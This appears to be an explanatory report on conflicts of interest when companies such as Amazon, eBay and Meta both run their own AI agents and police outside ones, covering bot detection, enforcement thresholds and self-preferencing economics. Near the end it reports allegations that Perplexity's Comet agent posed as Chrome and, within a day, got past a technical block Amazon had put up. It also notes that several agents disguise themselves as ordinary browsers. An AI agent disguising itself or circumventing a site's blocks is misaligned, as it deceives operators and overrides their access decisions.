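# Conflicts of interest when one company both deploys AI agents and polices them

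## What it means to run agents on a platform and police them

Companies that own online marketplaces, messengers and social networks decide which automated software may operate on them. Several of these companies now also run AI agents on the same services, which creates a conflict of interest because they write and enforce the rules for software that competes with their own. This conflict matters more as people use agents to shop, message and search, because the owner of a service can decide whose agents may work there.

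### Platforms, agents and accounts

A platform is a service where many parties deal with one another under rules that its owner sets. The OECD's *An Introduction to Online Platforms and Their Role in the Digital Transformation* similarly defines an online platform as a digital service through which two or more interdependent groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, interact. Marketplaces, search engines, social media and app stores are all examples.

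An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone. A chatbot can answer a question about kettles, while an agent can go to an online shop, compare the kettles, put one in the basket and pay for it. In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, four British regulators describe this as a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf. Agents reached ordinary consumers only recently. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026.

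An account operated by software is called an automated account, or bot. The term also covers a single automated session inside a person's own account, and most of the present trouble comes from those sessions. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights*, an economic study of who should control this kind of use, that platforms developed on the assumption that the account holder was also the person at the keyboard. Outside software mostly did not log in as the user. Search engines indexed public pages, and developers connected through an API, an official interface whose terms the platform sets. An agent that logs in as a shopper needs no API because it uses permissions the shopper already has. The dispute is therefore over whether someone who may do something by hand may also choose software to do it for them.

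An agent is first-party if the company that owns the platform runs it, and third-party if anyone else does. The labels are relative to the platform, so on a shop's site the shop's assistant is first-party and a shopper's agent is third-party, even though the shopper may see the shop's assistant as the outsider.

Four kinds of firm commonly both run AI agents and police them. A marketplace can run its own shopping assistant while deciding which outside agents may buy there. Amazon did this when it blocked Meta's Muse agent, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. The owner of a messaging app can offer its own chatbot there and set the terms for rival chatbots, as Meta does on WhatsApp. A social network can run AI accounts among its users while removing other people's bots. A search engine or browser maker, such as Google,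 can build an agent into the product people use to reach everyone else's sites.

France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined such firms in *AI agents* (July 2026). It accepted that building an agent into an existing product may benefit users, but warned that these firms could restrict access to their key services through self-preferencing, which means favoring their own products over rivals' on a platform they control. It described this as a risk and expressly left open any future finding against a particular company.

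### What a conflict of interest is

In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare, and a secondary interest might be a payment from a drug company. Secondary interests are usually legitimate, but they become a problem when they influence judgment more than they should.

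The conflict lies in the circumstances, so it exists whether or not anyone acts on it. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to organisations as well as individuals, and also treats a conflict as only the potential for biased behaviour. A company that both deploys and polices AI agents therefore has a reason to be biased, but showing that it was biased in a given case takes further evidence.

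The National Academies give reasons for looking at a company's circumstances rather than its motives. Outsiders can rarely infer a motive from many small judgments, and an institution's motives are usually harder to read than a person's. A serious attempt to find out would also be intrusive and slow. Judging the decisions themselves is difficult too, because the people affected often lack the knowledge to do it, and those who have the knowledge may reach their view after the damage. Many decisions are also close calls. The same difficulties apply to decisions about bots, since companies make a great many of them and outsiders see very little of how they are made.

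The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a shop doesn't owe a rival's agent the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient, and nobody expects a shop to be indifferent to its own sales. But a shop that bars an agent on customer safety grounds is asking its customers, and sometimes a court, to accept its judgment about safety, and the definition of a conflict of interest applies to that judgment.

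### The four steps of policing

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a kettle. The agent opens a browser and logs in to the shopper's account at an online marketplace. The marketplace has its own AI assistant, which could have sold the shopper the same kettle. The marketplace's policing can affect the agent at four points between the login and the purchase.

The shop first writes a rule, mainly in its terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. Williams-Sonoma, an American cookware and furniture retailer, did this in October 2026, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*. Its new terms forbid customers to let any agent, assistant or bot use their accounts or buy for them without the company's written permission, even if the customer has given permission. The company's own agent, Olive, looks set to be the only one on its website. Williams-Sonoma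 is mainly a retailer, so it is a platform only in a loose sense, but a marketplace could adopt the same wording. Terms like these carry some legal weight. In August 2026, a US appeals court weakened the use of anti-hacking law against shopping agents but still left companies free to set rules through their terms.

A second kind of rule addresses machines directly. Robots.txt is a plain text file in which a site's owner asks crawlers, the programs that visit pages automatically, to stay away from all or part of the site. The method dates from 1994, and the current standard is *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. The file names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not visit. If two rules conflict, the more specific one applies, and if no rule covers a page, the crawler may visit it. The standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization," so nothing stops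 a crawler from ignoring them unless the owner has built a separate barrier.

It is also not settled whether robots.txt covers the kettle agent, which acts for one person at one moment. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) compares what AI companies say about fetching pages at a user's request. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to such visits, since a human started them. Anthropic says that its bots respect the file and makes no exception for these visits. The shop and the agent's maker can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the file applies.

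Next the shop grants, prices or refuses access. It can admit every agent, admit only those that ask permission, or charge for an API and measure each customer's use. Charging is harder when an agent logs in as the shopper, because the shop sees it as another customer. A high enough price can also work as a refusal, while the shop's own assistant pays nothing or the company pays itself. Some shopping sites accept outside agents and others block them, according to Marketplace's radio report *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed the same Meta agent that Amazon banned, according to Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026).

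A rule against agents has little effect unless the shop can find them, so the third step is detection. The simplest clue is the user-agent string, a short text sent with each request that names the software, but any program can send any name. Sites therefore also check the reputation of the internet address, traces left by a browser running without a screen, and whether requests arrive faster than a person could click. A site may also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for machines.

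All of these have weakened. Agents can now operate an ordinary browser and avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave older bots away, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented 30 agents and found only seven whose makers publish stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site can check. Six explicitly present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to each request, which a site can verify against a published key. Such a signature is one form of agent credential, which is proof of which agent is acting and, in some designs, for whom.

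In the meantime, honesty can put an agent at a disadvantage. A fifth to a quarter of sites refuse an agent that declares itself, according to measurements in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), while Anthropic's verified fetcher gets in. A few companies that filter traffic for many sites largely determine which agents get in, so in the kettle example, the shop may never have made a decision about this particular agent. A rule that every agent must identify itself, such as Williams-Sonoma's, mostly gives the shop power over the agents that comply.

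The last step is punishment, which may or may not be open to appeal. The shop can demand another CAPTCHA, slow the pages down, end the session, cancel the order or ban the account. A ban affects the shopper directly, while the agent's maker may lose only one customer's business at one shop. Williams-Sonoma's terms make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, authorised or not. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product has threatened to ban users who even experiment with this kind of automation.

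Detectors also produce false positives, which are harmless accounts or sessions wrongly flagged, such as a shopper who types fast and uses a privacy tool. An appeal is supposed to correct these errors, but it can do so only if the shopper is told of the penalty and the reason for it, and if a reviewer can overturn the first decision. Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms often block or degrade agents in secret, which prevents appeals because people can't contest a penalty they don't know about. A shopper whose agent keeps timing out will probably conclude that the agent is bad at shopping and not suspect a penalty.

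### Legitimate reasons to restrict bots

Fraud is the most obvious reason to police agents. A shop's fraud checks rely partly on customers behaving differently from thieves' scripts, and that difference shrinks when honest customers use software too. A thief with a stolen password and an agent can look much like a shopper with an agent. Criminals can also route their traffic through home internet connections to pass for ordinary users. A shop that does nothing will have to answer to customers whose cards were charged for purchases they didn't make.

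Automated visits also use server capacity. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports that page fetches triggered by people asking an AI assistant grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many sites. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. Those platforms have a stake in the argument, and most automated load still comes from programs that collect training data rather than from agents acting for shoppers. In 2000 a US court stopped an auction aggregator whose crawler made up only about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later the California Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails, because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers.

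Privacy raises a harder problem because shoppers can consent only for themselves. A shopper's account may hold messages from merchants, or the home address of a friend who once received a gift, and those people never agreed to let an outside company's software read this information. Zhang and Xu argue that an agent's maker will tend to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties because it does not bear all of that harm. They therefore do not support an unconditional right for users to send in any agent they like. They prefer to protect agents that meet checkable standards, such as limits on data collection and a way for the user to revoke access, and let the platform refuse the rest.

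Advertising is the contested case, partly because it raises two different complaints. The first concerns merchants, who pay the shop to show their products near the top of the page. If an agent loads that page and the shop counts a view, a merchant has paid for attention that no person gave. That harms the merchant, and the shop is right to deal with it. The second complaint is that the shop earns less when people stop looking at its pages. Zhang and Xu include bypassing advertising among platforms' legitimate reasons to regulate automation. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising revenue can justify a block, since people may lawfully use ad blockers and an agent has much the same effect. The first complaint seems stronger, though the shop could often resolve it by not charging merchants for views by agents.

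That is an example of a more general test that Pattison and colleagues borrow from law. A restriction should serve its stated aim, no milder measure should achieve the same aim, and the restriction should not do more harm than good. If server load is the only worry, a cap on requests per minute would probably be enough, so a total ban would fail the second condition. Pattison and colleagues want wide access for agents, and under their test the platform bears the burden of proof. They still accept a fairly long list of valid grounds for restriction, including preventing the sale of controlled substances and protecting places meant for humans, such as support groups.

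The test is hard for outsiders to apply. Suppose the shop refuses every automated session except those of its own assistant. That setting stops both a thief with a stolen password and a rival agent trying to buy a kettle. The shopper sees the same failed login whether the shop meant to block thieves or rival agents.

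## Why the double role changes enforcement decisions

Outsiders can work out which sessions a company has an interest in refusing, even though they cannot infer its motive from a failed login. Suppose the shop in the kettle example has a detector that scores each automated session by how likely it is to be harmful. The shop must still choose the score at which it blocks a session. The most profitable threshold depends on what the shop earns from a harmless session, and it may earn much more from its own agent's sessions than from a rival's.

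### A threshold that moves with revenue

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that a session is harmful, H the harm to the shop if it admits a harmful session, and V the value to the shop of admitting a harmless one. Blocking saves the shop H if the session is harmful and costs it V if the session is harmless. On average, then, blocking pays when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

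which is the same as p > V / (V + H). If H is 9 and V is 3, the threshold is 3/12, or 0.25, so the shop should block any session that has more than a one-in-four chance of being harmful.

Now suppose an outside agent runs the session. It takes the shopper straight to a kettle, past the sponsored listings and the shop's own assistant, so the shop loses 2 of the 3 it would have earned. V falls to 1 and the threshold to 1/10, or 0.10. The shop's own agent can recommend the shop's own kettle and collect data about the shopper, so assume a harmless session with it is worth 5. Its threshold is 5/14, or about 0.36.

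The table applies these thresholds to a hundred sessions, each with a one-in-five chance of being harmful. Blocking all of them would stop 20 harmful sessions, saving the shop 180, and turn away 80 harmless ones.

| Who runs the session | V | Shop blocks when p exceeds | Cost of losing 80 harmless sessions | Best choice for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that diverts nothing | 3 | 0.25 | 240 | Allow |
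| An outside agent that diverts 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 80 | Block |
| The shop's own agent | 5 | 0.36 | 400 | Allow |

In this example, the shop can treat the two agents unequally without anyone acting in bad faith. The detector can give identical behaviour an identical score, and the staff may never mention a competitor. A fraud team told to minimise the company's losses would arrive at the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.36 by trial and error, and so would software tuned to the same goal. The shop would still refuse the outside agent's customers at scores it accepts from its own agent.

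A referee with no stake in the sale would keep the threshold at 0.25, because it would still count the 2 that the shop loses to the outside agent. That 2 goes to the shopper as a better price or to another company as income. The double role therefore lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.10. If the agent diverted all 3, V would be zero and the shop would gain by blocking sessions that were almost certainly harmless.

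H can also be too low, because it includes only the harm that reaches the shop. If fraud costs 9 in total but customers bear 6 of it, the shop acts as though H were 3, and the threshold for its own agent rises to 5/8, or about 0.63. The same company can therefore be too strict with rivals and too lenient with software that earns it money.

Even with the same threshold for every agent, the shop may block its own agent less often because that agent's sessions are safer. The shop can test it before release, read its logs and fix its faults. An agent from an unknown maker may warrant a higher p, and a neutral threshold of 0.25 would then block it more often. To tell whether the thresholds differ, an outsider would need the scores, which the shop holds, as well as the blocks.

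### When it pays to shut rivals out

Economists call it foreclosure when a company shuts rivals out of customers or inputs they need to compete. This takes both ability and incentive. A shop has the ability if agents can't reach the same customers another way and the shop can tell which sessions to refuse. A shop that sells the same kettle as everyone else has little ability, because the shopper can send the agent elsewhere. A messaging app that holds all of someone's contacts has more. A company has the incentive when its own agent gains more from a rival's absence than the company loses in sales, fees and goodwill.

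Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out the incentive in a neighbouring market. A company there sells app developers access to its AI model and also runs an app of its own. It never refuses anyone or undercuts anyone's price. It only decides how good a service each app gets, for instance how fast the model responds and which features are available. In slightly changed notation, the company gives rivals worse service than its own app when

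α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > a × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the company's own app gains from the difference in service. This gain depends on how much of an app's quality comes from the model (α), the company's profit margin on its own app (m), that app's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue the company loses when worse service drives rivals away. This loss depends on the price of access (a), the chance that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to quality (η) and the quality rivals now get (q).

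Discrimination therefore grows with the margin on the company's own product and shrinks when rivals pay well for access or can easily leave. Agents that log in as the shopper pay no access fee, so the right side of the inequality is zero, and the shop's only reason to allow them is the sales they bring.

The model has two extensions that apply to policing as well as pricing. In the first, developers who have built on a service find it expensive to move, so the company does best by treating them equally at first and later worsening their service to the point where they would just be willing to leave. Besanson calls this "open early, closed late." In the second, an assistant chooses which tools to send users to. The assistant's owner favours its own tools more when its margin is higher, users pay less attention and outsiders find the choice harder to observe. Poor service also does lasting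 damage, because a rival that sells less has less reason to improve its product.

The inequality is more useful than Besanson's numbers. The paper offers them as a comparative mapping of risk, not as estimates, but even as a comparison they are inconsistent with its own formula. The gap in service should equal the left side of the inequality minus the right side, divided by a cost parameter that the paper sets to 1. The paper reports a gap of about 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the inputs it lists can't give more than about 0.08, because S × (1 − S) is never above a quarter. The model also has only one provider, and Besanson accepts that the incentive weakens where developers can switch easily.

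Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers who pay for access, so the paper's model implies that it has almost no reason to favour its consumer chatbot over apps built on its technology. The incentive to favour its own product is stronger in coding tools, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with its customers' products. Besanson found no public evidence of preferential treatment there as of April 2026.

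### Marketplaces that sell against their own sellers

Economists have studied the double role most closely in marketplaces like Amazon that host outside sellers and also sell their own goods. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) model a ban on combining the two roles. They find that the ban can leave buyers worse off, even if the marketplace would otherwise copy sellers' products and favour its own versions. In the cases they consider most realistic, rules against copying and self-preferencing do better than a ban.

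That result has become a standard argument against breaking up marketplaces, but Bedre-Defolie and Anderson's *Online trade platforms* sets out conditions under which the combination may harm both buyers and sellers.

The milder remedy is also disputed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms*, observe that a marketplace profits from outside sellers but can have too many of them for its own purposes, since they take sales from its own products. It can limit their number by raising its commission, which pushes up prices, or by showing outside products less often. If the law forbids the second method, the marketplace relies more on the first. When it sells few products itself, commissions rise only a little, more sellers join and the ban can help. When its own range is large, commissions can rise so far that fewer sellers remain than before the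 ban and buyers pay higher prices.

Their model also suggests that not every marketplace deserves suspicion. A marketplace that doesn't have too many sellers treats everyone equally, because it earns more that way. A marketplace has an incentive to favour itself when its own range is large, overall demand is low or sellers can join cheaply. Joining is very cheap for agents, since an agent that can buy from one website can try another at almost no cost.

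Models like these need some care when the outsider is an agent instead of a seller, because they leave out fraud. A marketplace can hardly call it a security measure to show a rival's backpack less often, but it can say that about blocking a rival's agent, and sometimes it will be right. A rule against self-preferencing is harder to enforce when the company's explanation may be true and only the company has the evidence. Charging for access is still an option with agents. Hu and colleagues find that a flat fee for joining is better for both profits and welfare than showing sellers less often, because hidden sellers pay the cost of joining and then never reach a customer. An agent's maker similarly wastes effort when it has to guess why its sessions fail.

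### Whom a platform's own agent serves

The value of 5 for the shop's own agent was an assumption that needs a reason. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, offer one based on whom an intermediary works for. A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes between two and may also look after their own interests. They class today's large platforms with the matchmakers, and add that platforms also set the terms on which the two sides can meet. They argue that an agent built by such a company will serve the company's business interests. It can steer shoppers towards the company's own products or those of merchants who pay, learn more about each user than any website could, and work best with the company's other services.

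Agents run by large platforms are expected to be the default because these companies already have the users, the data and billions in AI spending to recover. They can also buy or obstruct smaller competitors, and many people will find it convenient to use the agent that comes with a familiar service.

A platform can build its rules into its own agent, so the agent refuses to do anything the platform disallows. With someone else's agent, the platform has to detect violations and punish them afterwards. It has a legitimate reason to trust its own agent more, because that agent is less likely to break the rules. But the user gets software that enforces the platform's rules against them, whether or not those rules are fair.

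If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the features that make the platform's agent more valuable to the platform often make it a worse representative of the shopper. They prefer an "agent advocate" that the user controls and that runs on the user's own device or an encrypted private server. Such an agent would skip advertisements and compare prices elsewhere, so it would probably divert more of the shop's revenue than any other agent. The threshold rule would therefore set the lowest threshold for the agent most loyal to the shopper.

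This position paper bases its argument on incentives and doesn't measure how any particular agent behaves. A third-party agent won't necessarily act in the user's interest either. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI and xAI hope to become platforms themselves, and an agent from a company with those plans may also steer shoppers.

A company's interest can also shape the rules long before it scores any session. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) discusses earlier software that promised to act for users, including ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of the interface that extensions use in its Chrome browser. Ad blockers had been able to inspect each request a page made and cancel it. Under the new interface, they have to give the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser limits how many can be active. The redesign weakened ad blockers in Chrome without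 banning them, and Google is the largest seller of the advertising that Chrome's own ad filter covers.

Google gave reasons that were not obviously pretexts. The old interface gave malicious extensions the same wide powers as honest ones, and the new design lets the browser work faster. About 90% of the blocking rules in the volunteers' lists that ad blockers relied on also went unused in typical browsing. Extension developers still disagree about how much blocking power the change removed. Gamba and colleagues can show that Google had a financial interest in the alternatives it chose among, but nobody outside the company can show that this interest decided the choice.

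They see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic created it and gave it to a foundation in December 2025. Anyone can propose changes, but a board of large member companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. User groups have no formal seat. Whether this matters for policing depends on how much the standard comes to determine what an agent may do on a given service.

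### Evidence that revenue moves enforcement

Companies rarely publish the thresholds they apply to agents, so most of the evidence on whether revenue affects enforcement decisions comes from other parts of their business.

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, audited product recommendations on Amazon's Indian site. They collected pages for 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries and counted how many other product pages recommended each item, both in the lists of items customers had viewed in the same session, which they call organic recommendations, and in the lists of sponsored products. The average Amazon-brand battery appeared on 46 other pages in the organic lists and 520 in the sponsored ones, while other companies' batteries averaged 11 and 9. Amazon's backpacks averaged 45 and 164, and other backpacks 34 and 52.

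Amazon's own products might be recommended more often because they are better, so researchers controlled for customer ratings, the number of ratings, the seller's rating and whether Amazon handled delivery. Amazon-branded batteries still received about 15 times as many sponsored recommendations as other batteries, and 2.6 times as many organic ones. Amazon-branded backpacks received slightly fewer organic recommendations than other backpacks but about twice as many sponsored ones, so Amazon was promoting backpacks that customers weren't especially inclined to look at.

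The audit has limits. It treats the organic lists as an unbiased baseline, though past advertising affects what people view. Amazon's own brands made up only about 0.3% of the batteries, so the average of 520 rests on fewer than twenty products. Advertisements always favour whoever bought the space, and shops have long promoted their own brands legally. Amazon differs in that it runs the auction for the space and can also reserve some of it. When Congress asked about this, Amazon said that it gives up advertising fees when it uses space for its own brands, and that it decides based on what customers will find most helpful. Dash and colleagues also cite a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon kept its largest rivals from buying advertisements against searches for its own devices, such as Fire TV. That would be closer to policing, because it limits competitors' access.

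Stronger evidence on enforcement comes from Meta. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained internal documents on how the company handles scam ads and reported on them in November 2025 in an article reproduced in full on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win ad auctions.

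Under the threshold rule, a 95% bar makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs the company 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one. This calculation slightly overstates the case against Meta, because a company with a milder penalty available (here, higher advertising prices) can reasonably save bans for near-certain cases. Meta said that its tests of the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in advertising revenue. But Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement that still ran, which offset some of the loss.

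The documents also show that Meta's calculation included little of the harm to scam victims. Meta doesn't have to repay their losses, so its own cost was mainly regulatory. In one document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to another, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with higher legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that this was company policy.

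In the first half of 2025, Meta also did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake counted toward the limit. "We have specific revenue guardrails," wrote the manager in charge. Fortune (2025) described the figure as the maximum revenue Meta was willing to give up, while Stone said it came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it worked as the manager described, it was a stronger constraint than a high threshold, because a team that has reached its limit has to leave even near-certain fraud in place.

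Meta also treated advertisers differently depending on how much they spent. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. The rule predicts this difference when V rises with the size of the customer. Part of the difference may be innocent, since an account that runs thousands of advertisements will collect more strikes than one that runs twenty, even at the same rate of abuse.

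A second Reuters article, reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, describes a crackdown on banned advertising from China. Meta estimated that scams and other banned content made up about 19% of its advertising revenue from the country. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, after what a document described as a change of strategy and follow-up from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. On either account, Meta had a way to halve the share of banned advertising but let much of it return.

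Meta says the documents give a selective picture. It reported that users' reports of scam advertisements fell 58% over 18 months. It had estimated that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods, and it planned to cut that share to 7.3% within a year. Stone called the 10.1% figure rough and too broad. Meta did enforce its rules against paying customers, but it appears to have set the pace partly by what enforcement would cost.

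The Meta case did not involve a rival. Meta was lenient with customers who brought in revenue, and the threshold rule predicts that the same calculation makes a company harsh with agents that reduce its revenue. The Meta documents support the general claim that revenue affects enforcement decisions, but they can't show how much it affects decisions about competitors' agents.

### The case for integration

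Several economists and lawyers think the suspicion goes too far. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that building an assistant into an existing service often improves it. One company can make the parts work together, and it avoids having two companies each add a markup to the same sale. A shop's own agent can also know what is in stock and how to handle a return. ICLE points to the American search case against Google, in which Judge Amit Mehta refused to forbid Google from favouring its Gemini assistant in Chrome. Mehta reasoned that Google's competitors favour their own AI products too, so a ban on Google alone would weaken competition. *Please, Help Yourself* (2021), from another American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, likewise favours case-by-case review over a blanket ban on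 self-preferencing.

A more basic objection is that a platform has little to gain by excluding a good product. Etro's *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (2023) reviews theoretical work suggesting that the conditions for harmful self-preferencing are rarely met. If outside sellers compete with one another, the marketplace already earns commission on their sales and has reason to recommend its own version only when buyers benefit. Li, Li and Luo's *Hybrid Platform Competition* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that marketplaces competing with each other add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to displace sellers.

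In the kettle example, the shop's incentive to exclude the outside agent depends partly on whether it can charge that agent. If it could charge 2 per session, V would return to 3 and the threshold to 0.25, and the shop would have no financial reason to treat the agent more harshly than other software. If it can't charge, perhaps because the agent logs in as an ordinary shopper, the incentive returns. Charging may not be enough if the shop fears a larger loss later. Shoppers who get used to starting with an outside agent may stop thinking of the shop as the place to begin, and a per-session fee doesn't make up for that.

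ICLE also argues that control of a popular service hasn't guaranteed success in AI. ChatGPT had roughly 86% of chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, while Meta AI had about 0.2%, even though Meta had placed it inside its own apps. This does show that distribution alone isn't enough, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. If the figures count visits to chatbots' websites, they leave out everyone who used Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They also describe chatbots that answer questions, which people can use without anyone else's permission, whereas an agent that shops or sends messages needs access to another company's service.

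The last defence of the double role is that customers will punish bad policing. A shop that tolerates fraud loses shoppers, and so does a shop that drives off useful agents when competitors admit them. Besanson describes a case where such pressure seems to have worked. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, whose models powered its Copilot assistant, and Copilot had access to hundreds of millions of business customers. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, and over roughly the same period Microsoft opened Copilot to Anthropic's competing models. Besanson credits both competition from Gemini and Claude and scrutiny from European regulators, so the case doesn't show that customer pressure alone would have been enough.

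This kind of discipline depends on customers being able to see what went wrong and go elsewhere. Online shoppers can often go elsewhere, because other shops sell the same kettle and Shopify has chosen to admit the agent that Amazon banned. Leaving a messenger is much harder unless the user's friends leave too. Seeing what went wrong is difficult on any platform. If a shop secretly blocks an agent, a shopper who thinks the agent is just slow will replace it and keep using the shop.

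It also matters who is harmed and whether customers leave as a result. Scam victims were harmed on Meta's services, but the company's internal comparisons weighed fines against revenue, which suggests that it didn't expect many of them to leave. The history of spam filters, another case Gamba and colleagues examine, shows the same problem when the policing works well. Large email providers replaced public blocklists with their own classifiers, and people received much less spam, but senders lost most of their ability to challenge a decision. The classifiers don't explain why a message failed to arrive, and the industry group that coordinates standards meets in private. The arms race with spammers may have made some of this unavoidable, a question Gamba and colleagues leave open. But recipients had no reason to switch providers over it, because their inboxes had improved. A shopper whose built-in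 assistant works well has just as little reason to leave a shop that blocks other people's agents.

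## Shopping sites that block outside agents and run their own

Amazon and eBay both offer shoppers an AI assistant and restrict assistants made by other companies. Neither company has to exempt its own software from its rules, because the rules impose duties on customers and sellers and let the company control access.

### Rules that need no exemption

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the contract every customer accepts, define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or company. Read literally, this includes Amazon's own tools, such as its shopping assistant, Rufus, and Auto Buy, which orders an item when its price falls far enough. But the section on agents applies "if you use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent," where "you" means the customer. The customer's agent must identify itself at all times and stay out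 if Amazon has asked it to. Amazon "may limit, including by technical measures," what any agent does, at its sole discretion.

Most of the detailed requirements are sensible, and a shop with no agent of its own could have written them just to prevent fraud. Every request must carry the label "Agent/" followed by the agent's name (Amazon's example is "Agent/AmazonAgent"). The agent may not imitate a person's typing speed, solve CAPTCHAs or get around a block, and it must answer truthfully when the site checks whether it is human.

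The discretion is harder to justify on those grounds. Amazon can tell an agent to leave without giving a reason, and the agent terms include no appeal. An outside agent that meets every technical requirement can therefore lose access suddenly, while Amazon has no reason to block Rufus. The wording was still in place on August 11, 2026, according to *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

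Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* applied a similar approach to merchants, requiring their AI agents to identify themselves as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and "cease access if Amazon requests." One merchant asked whether this covered GETIDA, a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon on sellers' behalf. If it does, Amazon can order software that recovers money from Amazon to stop accessing its systems. Another merchant complained that sellers can't scrape their own listings to catch Amazon's mistakes. By then, Amazon had introduced its own agents for sellers and advertisers (PPC Land, 2026).

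eBay built its rule around permission. Its user agreement of February 20, 2026 bars robots, scrapers and other automated tools unless eBay has agreed to them. The list now includes "buy-for-me" agents and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review," according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. A new version of the whole agreement took effect on June 28.

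eBay doesn't need its own permission, so the rule doesn't apply to the shopping agent it launched in May 2025. *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* (Mingas, 2026) describes that agent as recommending products and giving advice, so eBay can fairly reply that its agent doesn't do what the rule is mainly meant to stop. eBay says its restrictions keep interactions predictable and safe, and let it apply safeguards and usage limits.

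Requiring permission also lets eBay choose among outside agents. Its instructions to crawlers bar every automated agent except Google's shopping bot from shoppers' carts. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that ChatGPT is also exempt from the ban, because eBay has worked with OpenAI to test an agent. A list of approved partners is a reasonable way to enforce usage limits, since eBay can agree on them with each partner in advance. It also makes it easy for eBay to admit companies that bring in business and refuse those that compete with it. The maker of a refused agent would have trouble telling whether eBay was enforcing usage limits or keeping out a competitor.

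### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big court case over such rules concerned Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The user's browser then carries out those instructions on Amazon's site, so to Amazon the agent can look like a human customer.

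Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told it that Perplexity's AI products could not operate in the store, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise Comet's assistant and block it. Amazon alleges that Comet instead passed itself off as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon also says it contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September to object.

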